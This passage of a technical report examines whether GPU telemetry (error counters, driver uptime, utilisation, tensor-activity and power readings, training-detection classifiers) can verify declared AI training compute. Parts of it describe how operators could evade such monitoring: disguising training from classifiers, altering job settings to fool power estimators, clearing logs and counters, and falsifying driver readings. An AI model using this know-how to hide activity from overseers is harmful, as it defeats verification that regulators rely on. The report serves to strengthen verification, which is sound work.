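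Differences between cards increase the uncertainty. If the 162 errors came from faulty cards with ten errors each, about 16 cards would account for the total. The standard deviation would then be about 40 instead of 13, because each additional faulty card adds ten errors. Honest maintenance can also change the total, because removing a card from the cluster removes its lifetime count. Titan's operators took cards with double-bit errors out of service, and Delta's operators replaced two H100s because of memory faults.

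A verifier could measure the local error rate by reading every card at the start and end of a supervised period. To reduce the standard error of the rate to 10%, it would need about 100 errors, which 10,000 H100s would take 37 days to produce. The result would apply only as long as the cards, cooling and workload stayed much the same. Inspecting a sample would not help, because 100 randomly chosen H100s would average 1.6 uncorrected errors after 60 days and 1.0 after 38, which is too small a difference to distinguish the two periods.

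A verifier cannot work out the number of operations from these records. Even a perfect estimate of hours would leave the utilisation unknown, and a corrected bit looks the same whether the chip was multiplying at full speed or waiting for data.

### Identity, age and faulty counters

Error records are more useful for checking whether a card is the one the operator says it is. The aggregate count should never fall, and on Ampere and later GPUs nvidia-smi doesn't support clearing it. If the same serial number shows 40 lifetime errors in June and 12 in September, either a reading is faulty or somebody has altered the record or swapped the board. The repair records add detail that another card would be unlikely to match by chance. According to Microway's *Check for memory errors on NVIDIA GPUs*, GPUs also store the type and date of error events, which could help a verifier place an error before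 or after a declared run.

The records can also contradict an operator's claim that a batch of GPUs sat in storage during the run. New errors since the last inspection show that somebody switched the cards on with ECC enabled. Without an earlier inspection, the evidence is weaker because the errors could date from testing before the cards entered service.

An inspector can't take a count of zero uncorrected errors as a sign that a card is new. If all cards were equally prone to errors, about 98% of H100s would have no uncorrected error after the 60-day run, and about 61% would still have none after five years of continuous operation. Most cards in a cluster would therefore have no distinctive history of serious errors.

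Counters can also be wrong without tampering. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* (2025) describes H100s whose lifetime count of corrected on-chip errors reads 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest number a 64-bit counter can hold (2^64−1). Dell attributes the reading to a miscalculation and recommends driver version 570.124.06 or later.

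That number is obviously not a real count, but smaller errors are harder to spot. According to NVIDIA's change log for NVML, version 565 fixed a mismatch between the error counts in nvidia-smi and those that other programs got from the library. Version 575 changed the error-count function "to better account for transient vs. permanent errors". The same card may therefore give a different count after a driver update. An inspector who compares readings over time should note the driver version each time and ask the operator about any small discrepancy. nvidia-smi can also report whether the InfoROM's checksum is valid. The checksum can reveal corrupted contents, but not a count that the driver calculated wrongly before saving it.

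### Seconds with the driver loaded

Since version 595 (2026), NVML has reported how long the driver has been loaded, which is closer to an hour meter than an error count is. This total doesn't depend on cosmic rays or on the quality of a particular card, and a verifier can compare it directly with the calendar. The nvidia-smi manual lists a similar field, called "Time Run", among the black-box data.

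Suppose an inspector reads the count of seconds the driver has been loaded on every card at the beginning and end of the 60 days. If each count rises by 3,283,200 seconds, the driver was loaded for 38 days. Programs normally reach the GPU through the driver, so accurate counts would support the developer's claim of a 38-day run. They would also limit any training on those cards to a total of 38 days, whenever in the 60 days it took place.

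The verifier would learn much less from a rise of the full 60 days. With persistence mode on, the total keeps rising while a GPU is idle, so the developer could have trained for 38 days and left the machines on for the other 22. With the mode off, the total may be closer to the hours of actual use. The verifier would need to know which setting applied throughout the period, not just on the day of the inspection.

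A crash might also erase some recorded time, if the total in the InfoROM is only as recent as the last flush. This loss is probably small, because with eight GPUs per machine, the nearly 300 breakdowns in the example amount to about one for every four machines over the whole run. A verifier could watch how often the timestamp of the latest flush changes to estimate how much time each breakdown might have erased.

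The total's larger limitation is its lack of dates. A single reading of 20,000 hours shows that a card has been in service for a long time but not in which months, so an inspector who first reads it after the run can't separate the run's hours from earlier ones. The total also doesn't distinguish a GPU used for the 60 days to train a model from one used to answer users' questions or left idle.

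## How much computation can be worked out from these records?

Suppose every record in the example is honest and complete. The accounting log shows that 10,000 GPUs worked for 60 days, and their utilisation reading stays near 100% throughout. The verifier then knows the number of chips and the duration, and can look up the peak speed, but still needs to know what share of that peak the chips achieved. The verifier can't get this from the reading that NVIDIA labels "GPU utilisation".

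### Why a busy GPU may be doing little arithmetic

NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of the sample period in which one or more kernels were executing. A kernel is a piece of a program that runs on the GPU, such as a single matrix multiplication. The usual server version of the H100 has 132 processing units, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), that share a kernel's work. If a kernel runs on only one SM for the whole sample period, the reading is 100% even though the other 131 are idle. Time that a kernel spends waiting for data from memory or another GPU also counts towards the reading.

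This happens constantly in training, because GPUs have to exchange results between calculations and often use kernels to do it. A run can therefore show utilisation near 100% while its MFU is anywhere in the usual range of 20% to 60%. For the example, that range gives between 1.0×10^25 and 3.1×10^25 FLOP. The lower end is just above the EU threshold of 10^25, but a badly organised run could have an MFU below 20%. A 38-day run would come to between 6.6×10^24 and 2.0×10^25 FLOP, so even accurate records would not show whether it had crossed the threshold.

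The reading sets an upper limit on computation, because a GPU that was busy 25% of the time cannot have averaged 30% of its peak speed. This limit can only catch developers who overstate their computation, while a developer trying to stay under a threshold would understate it. An upper limit is more useful for showing that a small run stayed under the threshold. In ten days, 10,000 GPUs could do at most 8.6×10^24 operations with 16-bit numbers, so if the records confirm the ten days and the number format, the verifier can rule out a higher total without knowing the MFU.

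### Work that the chip does and the EU doesn't count

MFU covers only the arithmetic that the model requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) covers everything the chip calculates, both as a share of the same peak. They differ mainly because of recomputation. The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that are needed again in the backward pass. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so training programs often discard some or all of them and calculate them again.

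Full activation recomputation repeats the whole forward pass, so the GPU does eight operations per parameter per token instead of six. An MFU of 40% then corresponds to an HFU of 53%. A run accurately declared at 10^25 FLOP may therefore have executed 1.33×10^25. If the same chips also spent an eighth of that amount on safety evaluations and failed experiments, the total would be 1.5×10^25. Programs that recompute only some activations do between six and eight operations per parameter per token, so the verifier has to ask for the training program's settings.

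The European Commission's (2025) guidelines exclude recomputation, so in this respect the EU counts model FLOP. But their hardware formula uses "the average percentage of GPU utilisation" without specifying which kind. In the example, a provider could enter an MFU of 40%, an HFU of 53% or an NVML reading of 98%, and get 2.1, 2.8 or 5.1×10^25 FLOP. Only the first figure fits the rule on recomputation. The choice matters most just below the threshold. If a model required 8×10^24 operations, a provider using HFU would report about 1.07×10^25 FLOP, and the model would appear to have crossed the threshold. The excess is 25% of the reported figure, so the report would still be within the permitted error of 30%.

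Breakdowns also make chips repeat work, because the job has to restart from its last saved copy. This seems to matter much less. GPU failures interrupted the training of Llama 3 about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these interruptions reduced its MFU by only 1%.

In some kinds of training, the hardware records are better evidence than the parameter formula. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 operations to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both. A formula that covered only the learning steps would miss more than 99% of the work, but the chips' records would include it. Those records would not include work done on other people's chips. For example, a developer might generate private training data by sending requests to another company's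 model, and that computation also counts under the EU guidelines.

### Number formats, clocks and shared chips

NVML's utilisation reading doesn't show which number format a program used, although the format determines the peak speed. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, so 8-bit training produces twice the total of 16-bit training for the same hours and percentage of peak. The table gives the totals for the example cluster in units of 10^25 FLOP.

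| Share of peak achieved | 38 days, 16-bit | 38 days, 8-bit | 60 days, 16-bit | 60 days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 40% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

If the verifier knows neither the format nor the share of peak, even a confirmed duration of 60 days leaves a sixfold range.

Many training programs use several number formats, typically a short one for multiplying matrices and a longer one for simpler steps. Erben and colleagues consider the simpler steps negligible, so the verifier mainly needs the format of the matrix multiplications. If the developer changed that format partway through, the verifier needs a separate peak for each phase. Some NVIDIA chips have a mode that skips half of the multiplications when half of the parameters are zero in a fixed pattern. NVIDIA's data sheets list a doubled peak for this mode, and using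 that number for an ordinary run doubles the estimate.

The peak also assumes a particular clock speed. If a chip reaches 10^15 FLOP/s at 1.8 GHz and a power limit holds it at 1.44 GHz, it can reach at most 8×10^14 FLOP/s. MFU already includes this loss because it compares the work done with the full advertised peak. A developer who reports 40% MFU and also lowers the peak by a fifth counts the slowdown twice, which gives 32% of the advertised peak instead of 40%. This could be an honest mistake, and a verifier would see it only if the declaration gave the peak and the MFU separately.

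When several programs share a GPU, one might be training a model in 16-bit numbers while another answers users' questions in 8-bit. Erben and colleagues' advice to use the peak of the smaller format would then overstate the training compute, both by doubling the peak and by including the other program's work. A developer could avoid this by keeping the training it has to declare on separate machines, though Erben and colleagues warn that this may slow communication between the chips.

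Even with this information, the result is still an estimate. Erben and colleagues attribute this to driver configurations, compilation and the chip's instruction set. Compilation translates a program into instructions for the chip, and the same mathematics can become different instructions. For example, if the chip works most efficiently on blocks of 64 rows, the software may add 24 rows of zeros to a matrix of 1,000 rows to reach 1,024. The chip then does 2.4% more multiplications than the model requires.

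Differences of this size would rarely matter to a regulator, but in practice the estimates differ by more. Erben and colleagues compared estimates for 23 models whose compute the research organisation Epoch AI could estimate both from the hardware and from the model. They report that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4, with a wide spread. Part of the difference may come from guessed utilisation figures, which better records could replace.

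### Counters that come closer to the arithmetic

NVIDIA's GPUs have performance counters that record activity inside the chip in more detail. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) can collect them as "profiling metrics". The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, which documents a monitoring dashboard, describes these counters as the most accurate picture of what a GPU is doing.

Several of the counters still measure something other than arithmetic. "SM active" is the share of cycles in which a streaming multiprocessor (SM) has at least one warp, a group of 32 threads that run together. For the kernel that occupies a single SM, this counter would show less than 1% instead of 100%. But a warp waiting for data still counts as active. "Occupancy" is the number of warps an SM holds as a share of the maximum, and NVIDIA cautions that a higher value doesn't necessarily mean the GPU is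 working more effectively.

The most relevant counter is tensor activity. Tensor cores are the parts of the GPU that multiply matrices, which is nearly all of the arithmetic in training. NVIDIA defines tensor activity as the fraction of cycles in which the tensor pipeline was active, averaged over an interval. A verifier could turn it into an estimate like this:

operations = tensor activity × clock cycles in the interval × operations per cycle

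The number of operations per cycle is the peak speed divided by the clock speed used to calculate that peak. For a GPU with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s at 1.8 GHz, it is about 556,000. Suppose the GPUs in the example ran at an average of 1.44 GHz and their tensor activity averaged 50%. In 60 days, each GPU runs for 7.46×10^15 cycles, and its tensor cores are active in half of them. Multiplying the active cycles by 556,000 gives 2.07×10^21 operations per GPU, or 2.1×10^25 for the cluster. This matches the example's 40% of peak, because the tensor cores were active for half of the cycles and the chips ran at four-fifths of the assumed clock speed.

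An estimate built this way doesn't depend on the developer's MFU, so it offers an independent check on the declaration. It assumes that an active cycle represents a full cycle's worth of multiplication, and the verifier still has to know the number format. If the chips had used 8-bit numbers, the same 50% would mean 4.1×10^25 operations. The result is also a hardware total, so it includes recomputation and multiplications by padding zeros. With full recomputation, the verifier would have to multiply by six-eighths to compare it with an EU declaration, which would reduce 2.1×10^25 to 1.6×10^25.

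The operator has to collect these readings during the run. NVIDIA's drivers normally let only administrators read performance counters, though an administrator can give other users access. In Run:ai, NVIDIA's software for managing shared clusters, someone has to enable the profiling metrics first, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Profiling Metrics*. Run:ai can also show activity separately for 16-, 32- and 64-bit calculations and for the tensor cores. These breakdowns narrow down the number format somewhat, but a total for the tensor cores doesn't separate 8-bit from 16-bit multiplication.

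Counters can change from one generation of chips to the next. In a question about tensor counters on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user quotes the company's profiling tool as listing two pipelines, "Tensor" and "Tensor Core", each with its own counter. A verifier who read only one counter could miss a large part of the arithmetic. In another thread, *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, a user reports that one section of a partitioned GPU was active in 129% of its cycles, which is impossible. Each report comes from a single user, but they are still a good reason to run a job of known size on each type of chip before trusting its counters.

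### Estimating operations from electricity

Arithmetic takes energy, so a verifier can also estimate the number of operations from a GPU's power readings. A researcher tested this approach in 2026 in two small experiments. The estimator had access to readings from the machine but not to the code of the training program. Its basic formula was:

operations = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − overhead power × duration) ÷ energy per operation

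The researcher measured the idle power, then ran training jobs of known size to find the other constants. For instance, if a GPU draws 500 watts above idle for an hour, it uses 1.8 million joules of extra energy. If the overhead is 100 watts and data movement is negligible, 1.44 million joules remain for computation. At one joule per 10^12 operations, the GPU did 1.44×10^18 operations, or 4×10^14 per second.

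The researcher measured the true size of each job with a tool in PyTorch, a common software library for training models. The tool records the dimensions of the matrices in each multiplication and adds up the operations required. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes about 2 × m × k × n operations.

The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small NVIDIA GPU and a maximum power of 25 watts. The researcher ran 26 versions of a training script, with different model shapes and text lengths, and kept the 21 that held GPU utilisation above 80%. The researcher then split these jobs at random 200 times, each time using 14 to set the constants and the other seven to test the result. The average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the splits, at least one of the seven test jobs was off by more than 10%.

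The second experiment used two V100s, data-centre GPUs from 2017, joined by a fast link, and covered 88 versions of the script with ten runs of each. The estimator combined power readings from nvidia-smi with DCGM's readings of memory activity and of traffic on the link, and its median error was 15.1%. With power readings alone, the error fell to 12.9%. A small neural network that used all three readings reached 10.4%. Surprisingly, neither experiment used the tensor-activity counter, which reflects the arithmetic more directly than any of these signals.

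An error of 10% would be small enough for the example, because the verifier only has to distinguish 40% of peak from 25%, and an estimate 10% too low would still come to 36%. But the median error was 10.4%, so half of the errors were larger. Measuring more GPUs wouldn't necessarily help. Random noise in the sensors averages out over 10,000 cards, but much of the error in these tests came from differences between training jobs. All the cards in one run do the same kind of job, so they would probably share the same error.

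The researcher then tried to fool the V100 estimator by changing the training job, not the readings. Pausing the job for six seconds at three points made the monitoring program record four separate jobs. This would help a developer only if the verifier compared each job with the threshold separately, because the total energy would still include all four. Very short pauses after every training step didn't hide anything, and neither did capping the GPUs' power at levels from 300 down to 100 watts.

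Unusual job settings worked better. Processing many more texts at once, or changing how the model divides its attention calculations, pushed some estimates far from the true value. Under the strongest strategy, the median error was about 25%, and the worst single estimate was 41% too low. A 41% error would make the example's 40% look like 23.6%, which is within the range the declaration allows. The neural network was the most accurate method on ordinary jobs but the most vulnerable to manipulation. The researcher didn't test whether these settings would still produce a useful model, so it's unclear whether a developer could use them in practice. The researcher also acted as both attacker and defender, so a separate team might have found better tricks or failed to find these.

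The test used two V100s with a combined 16-bit peak of about 2.5×10^14 FLOP/s, and the example cluster is 40,000 times faster. Each V100 held a complete copy of a small model and trained it on random tokens. A frontier model is too large for one GPU, so developers split it across many, which then spend time waiting for data from each other over a network. GPUs draw power while they wait, and a test with two cards in one machine can't show how much this would distort the estimate.

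Number formats are also a problem. The V100 jobs all used 16-bit numbers, and shorter formats generally need less energy per operation, so an estimator calibrated on 16-bit jobs would probably undercount the operations in an 8-bit run. Erben and colleagues cite figures for an extreme case, BitNet, a model design with one-bit parameters. In BitNet, a multiplication and an addition together take 0.20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 7.66 for 16-bit numbers.

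A verifier would therefore have to recalibrate the estimator for each type of chip and each format, using jobs of known size. Running these jobs on one machine would take little computing time but would leave out the effects of the network. Using the whole cluster would be a heavy burden on the developer, because 880 runs like those on the V100s, at ten minutes each, would occupy all 10,000 GPUs for about six days.

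## Can telemetry show whether a GPU was training a model?

Even an exact count of operations would not be enough to show that a GPU was training a model, because the operator could declare the example run as 60 days of answering users' questions. Running a finished model (inference) uses the same chips as training and mostly the same kind of multiplication. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements such as power draw may allow a verifier to distinguish AI development from deployment.

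Telemetry might refute an operator's claim that its chips weren't training at all. It would not help much if the operator called the run exploratory research, because failed experiments are training too.

### Why training and inference leave different traces

A training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and then an optimiser update, which changes the model's parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory and involves little arithmetic, so the GPU's power draw dips briefly. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a current probe to classify work on an H200 GPU and found that the update distinguishes training most clearly.

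Training and inference also use memory differently. A training program has to hold the parameters, activations, gradients and optimiser state, and it usually allocates this memory early and keeps it. An inference program holds the parameters and a cache of intermediate results that grows and shrinks with users' conversations.

GPUs that train a model together have to combine their results at every step, which produces regular bursts of communication. GPUs that share an inference job also communicate, but the timing depends more on when requests arrive and how long the answers are.

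### A classifier built on nine readings

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether ordinary NVML readings are enough to tell whether a GPU is training a model. They read nine signals once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processing units and the memory, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between a GPU and its host. These readings don't expose the model's parameters or training data, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the work.

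The classifier needs to use changes in such signals over time as well as their averages, because other work can have similar averages to training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of work other than training on an H100 and calculated how many operations each did per byte of memory traffic. About 35% fell within the range for training. For example, a language model reading a long prompt processes many tokens at once, much like the forward pass in training.

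The data came from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and covered about 117 GPU-hours. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, and 421 of those were disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulation, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs.

Rahman and Tajdari cut each run into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each window, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They then trained a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, in this case 400, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree assigns a label by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the GPU was training a model.

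In the version meant for deployment, one forest classifies work as AI or non-AI, and a second classifies AI work as training or inference. The second forest receives no absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so an operator can't fool it just by running at levels typical of a chip built for inference.

Neighbouring windows from the same run look similar, so a classifier could score well on a run it had partly trained on. Rahman and Tajdari therefore divided the runs into five groups, keeping all the windows from each run together. They trained the classifier on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been the test group. Each workload had almost nine runs on average, so the test group could still contain other runs of workloads in the training groups. In a stricter test that left out one whole workload at a time, an early classifier for undisguised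 work still averaged 97.6%.

Across the full data set, the classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference.

The classifier also worked on GPU models that were not in its training data. When it was trained on eight of the nine models and tested on the one left out, its accuracy was at least 99.4% for the B200 and 100% for each of the others. These figures are higher than the overall 98.2%, probably because they exclude disguised training. Training on a variety of chips was important, since classifiers trained on a single consumer model often scored below 50% on data-centre GPUs.

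### Disguised training

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier on them, ending with 20 families of disguise. Once the classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected all training disguised that way. A real operator might invent a new disguise, so Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on each family after leaving that family out of its training data.

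| Type of disguise | Detected before any retraining | Detected when new to the retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how busy the GPU looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Imitating inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combining several of these on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreading the work over several GPUs | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
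| Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The average rate for unfamiliar disguises was 92.2%, or 95.2% excluding those that exploited knowledge of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari liken an attacker with this knowledge to a developer who has stolen the regulator's classifier. The 43% rate is for light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model. For disguised fine-tuning of a whole model, the rate was 87%. Light fine-tuning takes far less computation than training a frontier model from scratch, so the low rate matters less for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP than it would for a ban on all training.

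For large runs, the most relevant result is the detection rate of at least 99.6% for disguises that used several GPUs. Those tests used single machines with up to eight GPUs, whereas the example cluster would need 1,250 such machines connected by a network. Rahman and Tajdari expect communication to make larger runs distinctive too, which is plausible, but they did not test it. They also say the classifier recognises traffic on NVLink, the fast link between GPUs in a machine, but none of the nine signals measures that traffic. The classifier may have detected an indirect effect, such as changes in power while GPUs wait for each other.

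Some disguises increased power use outside the GPU. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's GPU power readings with a smart plug's readings for the whole computer. The rest of the computer drew about 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but between 180 and 230 watts during some disguises because they made the CPU work harder.

Training that nobody has tried to disguise can also look like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of many attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is inference. Rahman and Tajdari list no such runs in their data. A classifier might label nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's training as inference, because the search for moves took up most of the computation. The same problem would arise with synthetic training data, which a model generates through inference.

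### Does physics favour the verifier?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that telemetry can show whether a GPU was training a model. Because of the backward pass, training on a set of tokens takes three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same tokens. They conclude that training also takes three times as much energy, and that an operator can shift this energy use around but can't avoid it without giving up the training.

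One difficulty is that the verifier doesn't know how many tokens a GPU processed. In the time a training job takes to process one million tokens, an inference job on the same chip might process three million and draw about the same power. High energy use could therefore come from either training or a busy inference service.

Energy use doesn't track the amount of arithmetic very closely either. *TokenJoule* (2026), which presents an energy model for language models, gives 0.70 picojoules per 16-bit matrix operation on an A100 and about 105 picojoules per byte read from the GPU's main memory. Reading one byte takes about as much energy as 150 operations. When a model with 16-bit parameters generates an answer for a single user, the GPU uses about 210 picojoules per token to read each parameter's two bytes and 1.4 picojoules to do two operations with them.

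Training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which use 4.2 picojoules. It processes thousands of tokens together, so reading the parameters adds little energy per token. By this rough count, which leaves out all other memory traffic, inference for one user takes about 50 times as much energy per token as training. With 100 users at once, inference takes 3.5 picojoules per parameter for each token, slightly less than training. Training therefore doesn't reliably use three times as much energy per token as inference, even though it takes three times as many operations.

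An operator can also influence how much energy each operation takes. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied how much undeclared work an operator could run without making the power reading look suspicious. On A100s, it found a way to hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity, even assuming a perfect power meter.

Rahman and Tajdari's results don't depend much on the energy argument. The forest that separates training from inference isn't given absolute power levels, so it must distinguish them mainly by patterns over time. A better physical argument is that training has to update the parameters, and the operator can't hide the resulting pattern without giving something up.

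It is less clear how much extra time or compute disguising training takes. Rahman and Tajdari write that diluting training with other work would be uneconomic at frontier scale, but they did not measure this. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on a single H200 and found that they cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At those rates, the example run would take 83 to 195 days instead of 60. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which used simulated power data for a whole data centre, reports that the strongest disguise didn't slow the chips down. However, small-scale training with that disguise took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

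A determined developer might accept these drawbacks, substantial as they are. Dilution would also waste little compute if the other work came from paying customers. A company that already serves users on 50,000 GPUs could use a fifth of the GPUs' time for training and get as many GPU-hours as 10,000 dedicated GPUs would provide. Switching between the two jobs and coordinating so many machines would slow training somewhat, so the effective total would be lower. Still, the economic argument is weakest for the companies with the largest inference businesses, which are also among the most likely to train frontier models.

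### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

The 3.06% false-alarm rate applies to each 30-second window. If all 10,000 GPUs in the example were only serving users, the classifier would wrongly flag about 306 of them in every window. With 2,880 non-overlapping windows a day, that would produce about 881,000 false alarms a day and 53 million over the 60 days, too many for an inspector to investigate one at a time.

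A large training run would still be easy to spot. If the whole cluster were training without a disguise, the classifier would flag about 9,890 GPUs in each window instead of 306. A hidden job on 100 of the GPUs would be much harder to find, because there would be about 99 correct alarms and 303 false ones, so only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4% of alarms were correct, but more than 60% of their runs were training.

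If the errors occurred at random, the verifier could compensate for them by watching for longer. A GPU that was not training would produce about 88 false alarms a day and would very rarely exceed 130. A GPU that was training in disguise would produce more than 1,200 alarms a day if the classifier caught 43% of the windows. Kimpson and colleagues found a similar benefit in their simulations. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day their method caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

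The random forest's errors are probably not random, though. If it misclassifies an inference job as training, it will probably make the same mistake on that job an hour later. In the extreme case, the same 306 GPUs would trigger false alarms all day, and collecting more readings would not clear them. Rahman and Tajdari also say their data lacks inference services with many simultaneous users, which a large commercial cluster would often run. The false-alarm rate there could be quite different from 3%.

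A verifier could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher probability of training before flagging a GPU, but would then miss more disguised training. The verifier would probably do better to first test the classifier under supervision on the operator's ordinary inference work, then look for large groups of GPUs that trigger alarms together.

### The price of more detailed counters

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses performance counters that record each kernel in detail. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave identifies types of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy. That range isn't comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's own 98.2%, because Wave does not separate training from inference. The code published with the paper, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks whether a model that is answering requests is larger or smaller than a claimed size.

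Wave collects its counters with Nsight Compute, a tool for finding problems in GPU programs. Rahman and Tajdari put the added running time at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a job would take 13 to 54 times as long. Even at the lower figure, the 60-day run would take more than two years. A verifier could use the counters for a few short samples, but the operator would notice the slowdown and know when it was being inspected. Rahman and Tajdari suggest DCGM's readings of tensor activity and NVLink traffic as additional signals, and these seem more practical for a whole run.

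### When the readings are genuine

Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the readings are genuine. This is a reasonable assumption when a cloud customer tries to hide training from its provider, because the provider controls the host computer and the driver. Telemetry could also help against a developer that splits a run among several providers, since each could recognise its own part as training.

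Trusting the readings is a much bigger assumption when the operator is hiding training from a regulator. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari assume special hardware that prevents the operator from changing the readings or sending false ones. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, instead look for timing and memory measurements that remain useful when neither the host nor the GPU is trustworthy. With ordinary NVML readings, an operator could send the verifier a recording of real inference while the GPU was training, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier would detect this.

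## What can an operator with privileged access change?

On an ordinary GPU server, telemetry reaches the verifier through software that the operator can replace. NVIDIA also documents functions that let an administrator clear some of the records.

### Where the operator's control ends

A power reading passes from the GPU's firmware through the driver and NVML to nvidia-smi, which prints it or saves it to a file. An operator with root access can edit that file or install an altered version of nvidia-smi, NVML or the driver that returns a different number.

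The firmware is harder to alter. NVIDIA signs it cryptographically so the GPU can reject code that doesn't come from the company. An operator can therefore generally change the driver but not the firmware. This limit may not always hold, and Monfared and colleagues also consider a setting in which someone has modified the GPU's firmware.

The signature protects the firmware, but not the readings the firmware sends to the host. If the firmware correctly measures 600 watts, an altered driver can still report 400. To prevent this, the chip would have to sign each reading before the driver received it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses secure areas in chips that shield code and data even from the hardware's owner, but says that using them on AI chips for governance still requires research and development.

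Reinstalling all the host's software doesn't erase the InfoROM. However, the driver, which is part of the operator's software, writes the records there, and a verifier normally reads them through the driver too.

Instruments outside the GPU do not rely on the driver. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) checked declared work against the current a GPU drew.

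### Customers and operators

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a hardware operator, who controls all the software on the machine, from a cloud tenant, who controls its own programs but not the host's operating system or hardware. An operator can change the telemetry readings, whereas a tenant can disguise training as something else but the provider still gets true readings of the disguised work.

According to NVIDIA's *Device Commands*, every function that changes the state of a GPU requires administrator rights, and other users get an error if they call one. An administrator can open certain restricted functions to ordinary users, but that access ends when the driver unloads.

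The same permissions can prevent an honest customer from using the performance counters as evidence. Cloud customers often run their programs in containers, which are isolated environments on a shared host. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains that a program in a container can use the counters only if the host's administrator allows it. A developer that rents its GPUs may therefore need the provider's help to support its declaration.

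Some customers have much more control than Rahman and Tajdari's tenant. A customer who rents a whole physical machine usually gets root access, and one who rents a virtual machine with a directly assigned GPU typically runs their own copy of the driver. Either customer can clear or falsify the driver's records as easily as an operator can. The provider then has to rely on what it can observe from outside the rented machine, such as power use, network traffic and billed hours.

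### What an administrator can clear

NVIDIA documents two functions that erase entries from the accounting log. One clears the entries for programs that have finished, but not for those still running. The other turns accounting off, which clears every entry. Partitioning a GPU also forces accounting off, so it probably clears the log too.

None of the documented accounting functions records when someone last cleared the log, so a log that an administrator cleared on purpose looks the same as one that a reboot emptied. An operator hardly needs the clearing functions, because a reboot has the same effect and is easier to explain. Even a customer without administrator rights can displace old entries by starting many new programs, since each one takes a place in the circular buffer.

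An administrator can also set the volatile error counts to zero immediately. This resets the detailed counts as well as the totals, but not the lifetime (aggregate) counts. If a card's lifetime count has risen by three since the last inspection but its volatile count is zero, someone reset the volatile count or the driver reloaded after the errors occurred.

On data-centre cards older than Ampere, such as the V100, an administrator can clear the lifetime counts too. According to NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, this doesn't work on Ampere and later GPUs, which include the A100, H100 and B200. NVIDIA's *GPU ECC Interface* (2026), which describes a similar function for Windows, doesn't mention this exception. The manual is probably the better guide because AI clusters mostly run Linux. An inspector could check by trying to clear the counts on a spare card.

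Clearing the lifetime error counts on an older card can leave evidence. The driver retires a page of memory only after errors in it, and the retirement is permanent once it takes effect. If a V100 shows three retired pages but no lifetime errors, somebody has probably cleared the counts, although a fault in the stored data could have the same result.

On newer cards, remapped rows of memory stay remapped for the life of the GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*. But if a memory bank runs out of spare rows, the GPU can reassign a spare from corrected errors to an uncorrected one. The count of remappings due to corrected errors might therefore fall without tampering.

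An operator could also turn ECC off, which stops the GPU from counting new errors. The existing lifetime counts would remain, and according to NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement*, the driver would keep avoiding pages it had already retired. But the developer would be training without protection against memory errors, which could damage the model or crash the run. The lack of new errors would also be suspicious, because the example run should produce about 162 uncorrected errors on H100s. A count of zero is practically impossible even if the true rate is well below the one measured on Delta.

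| Record | Who can clear or change it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
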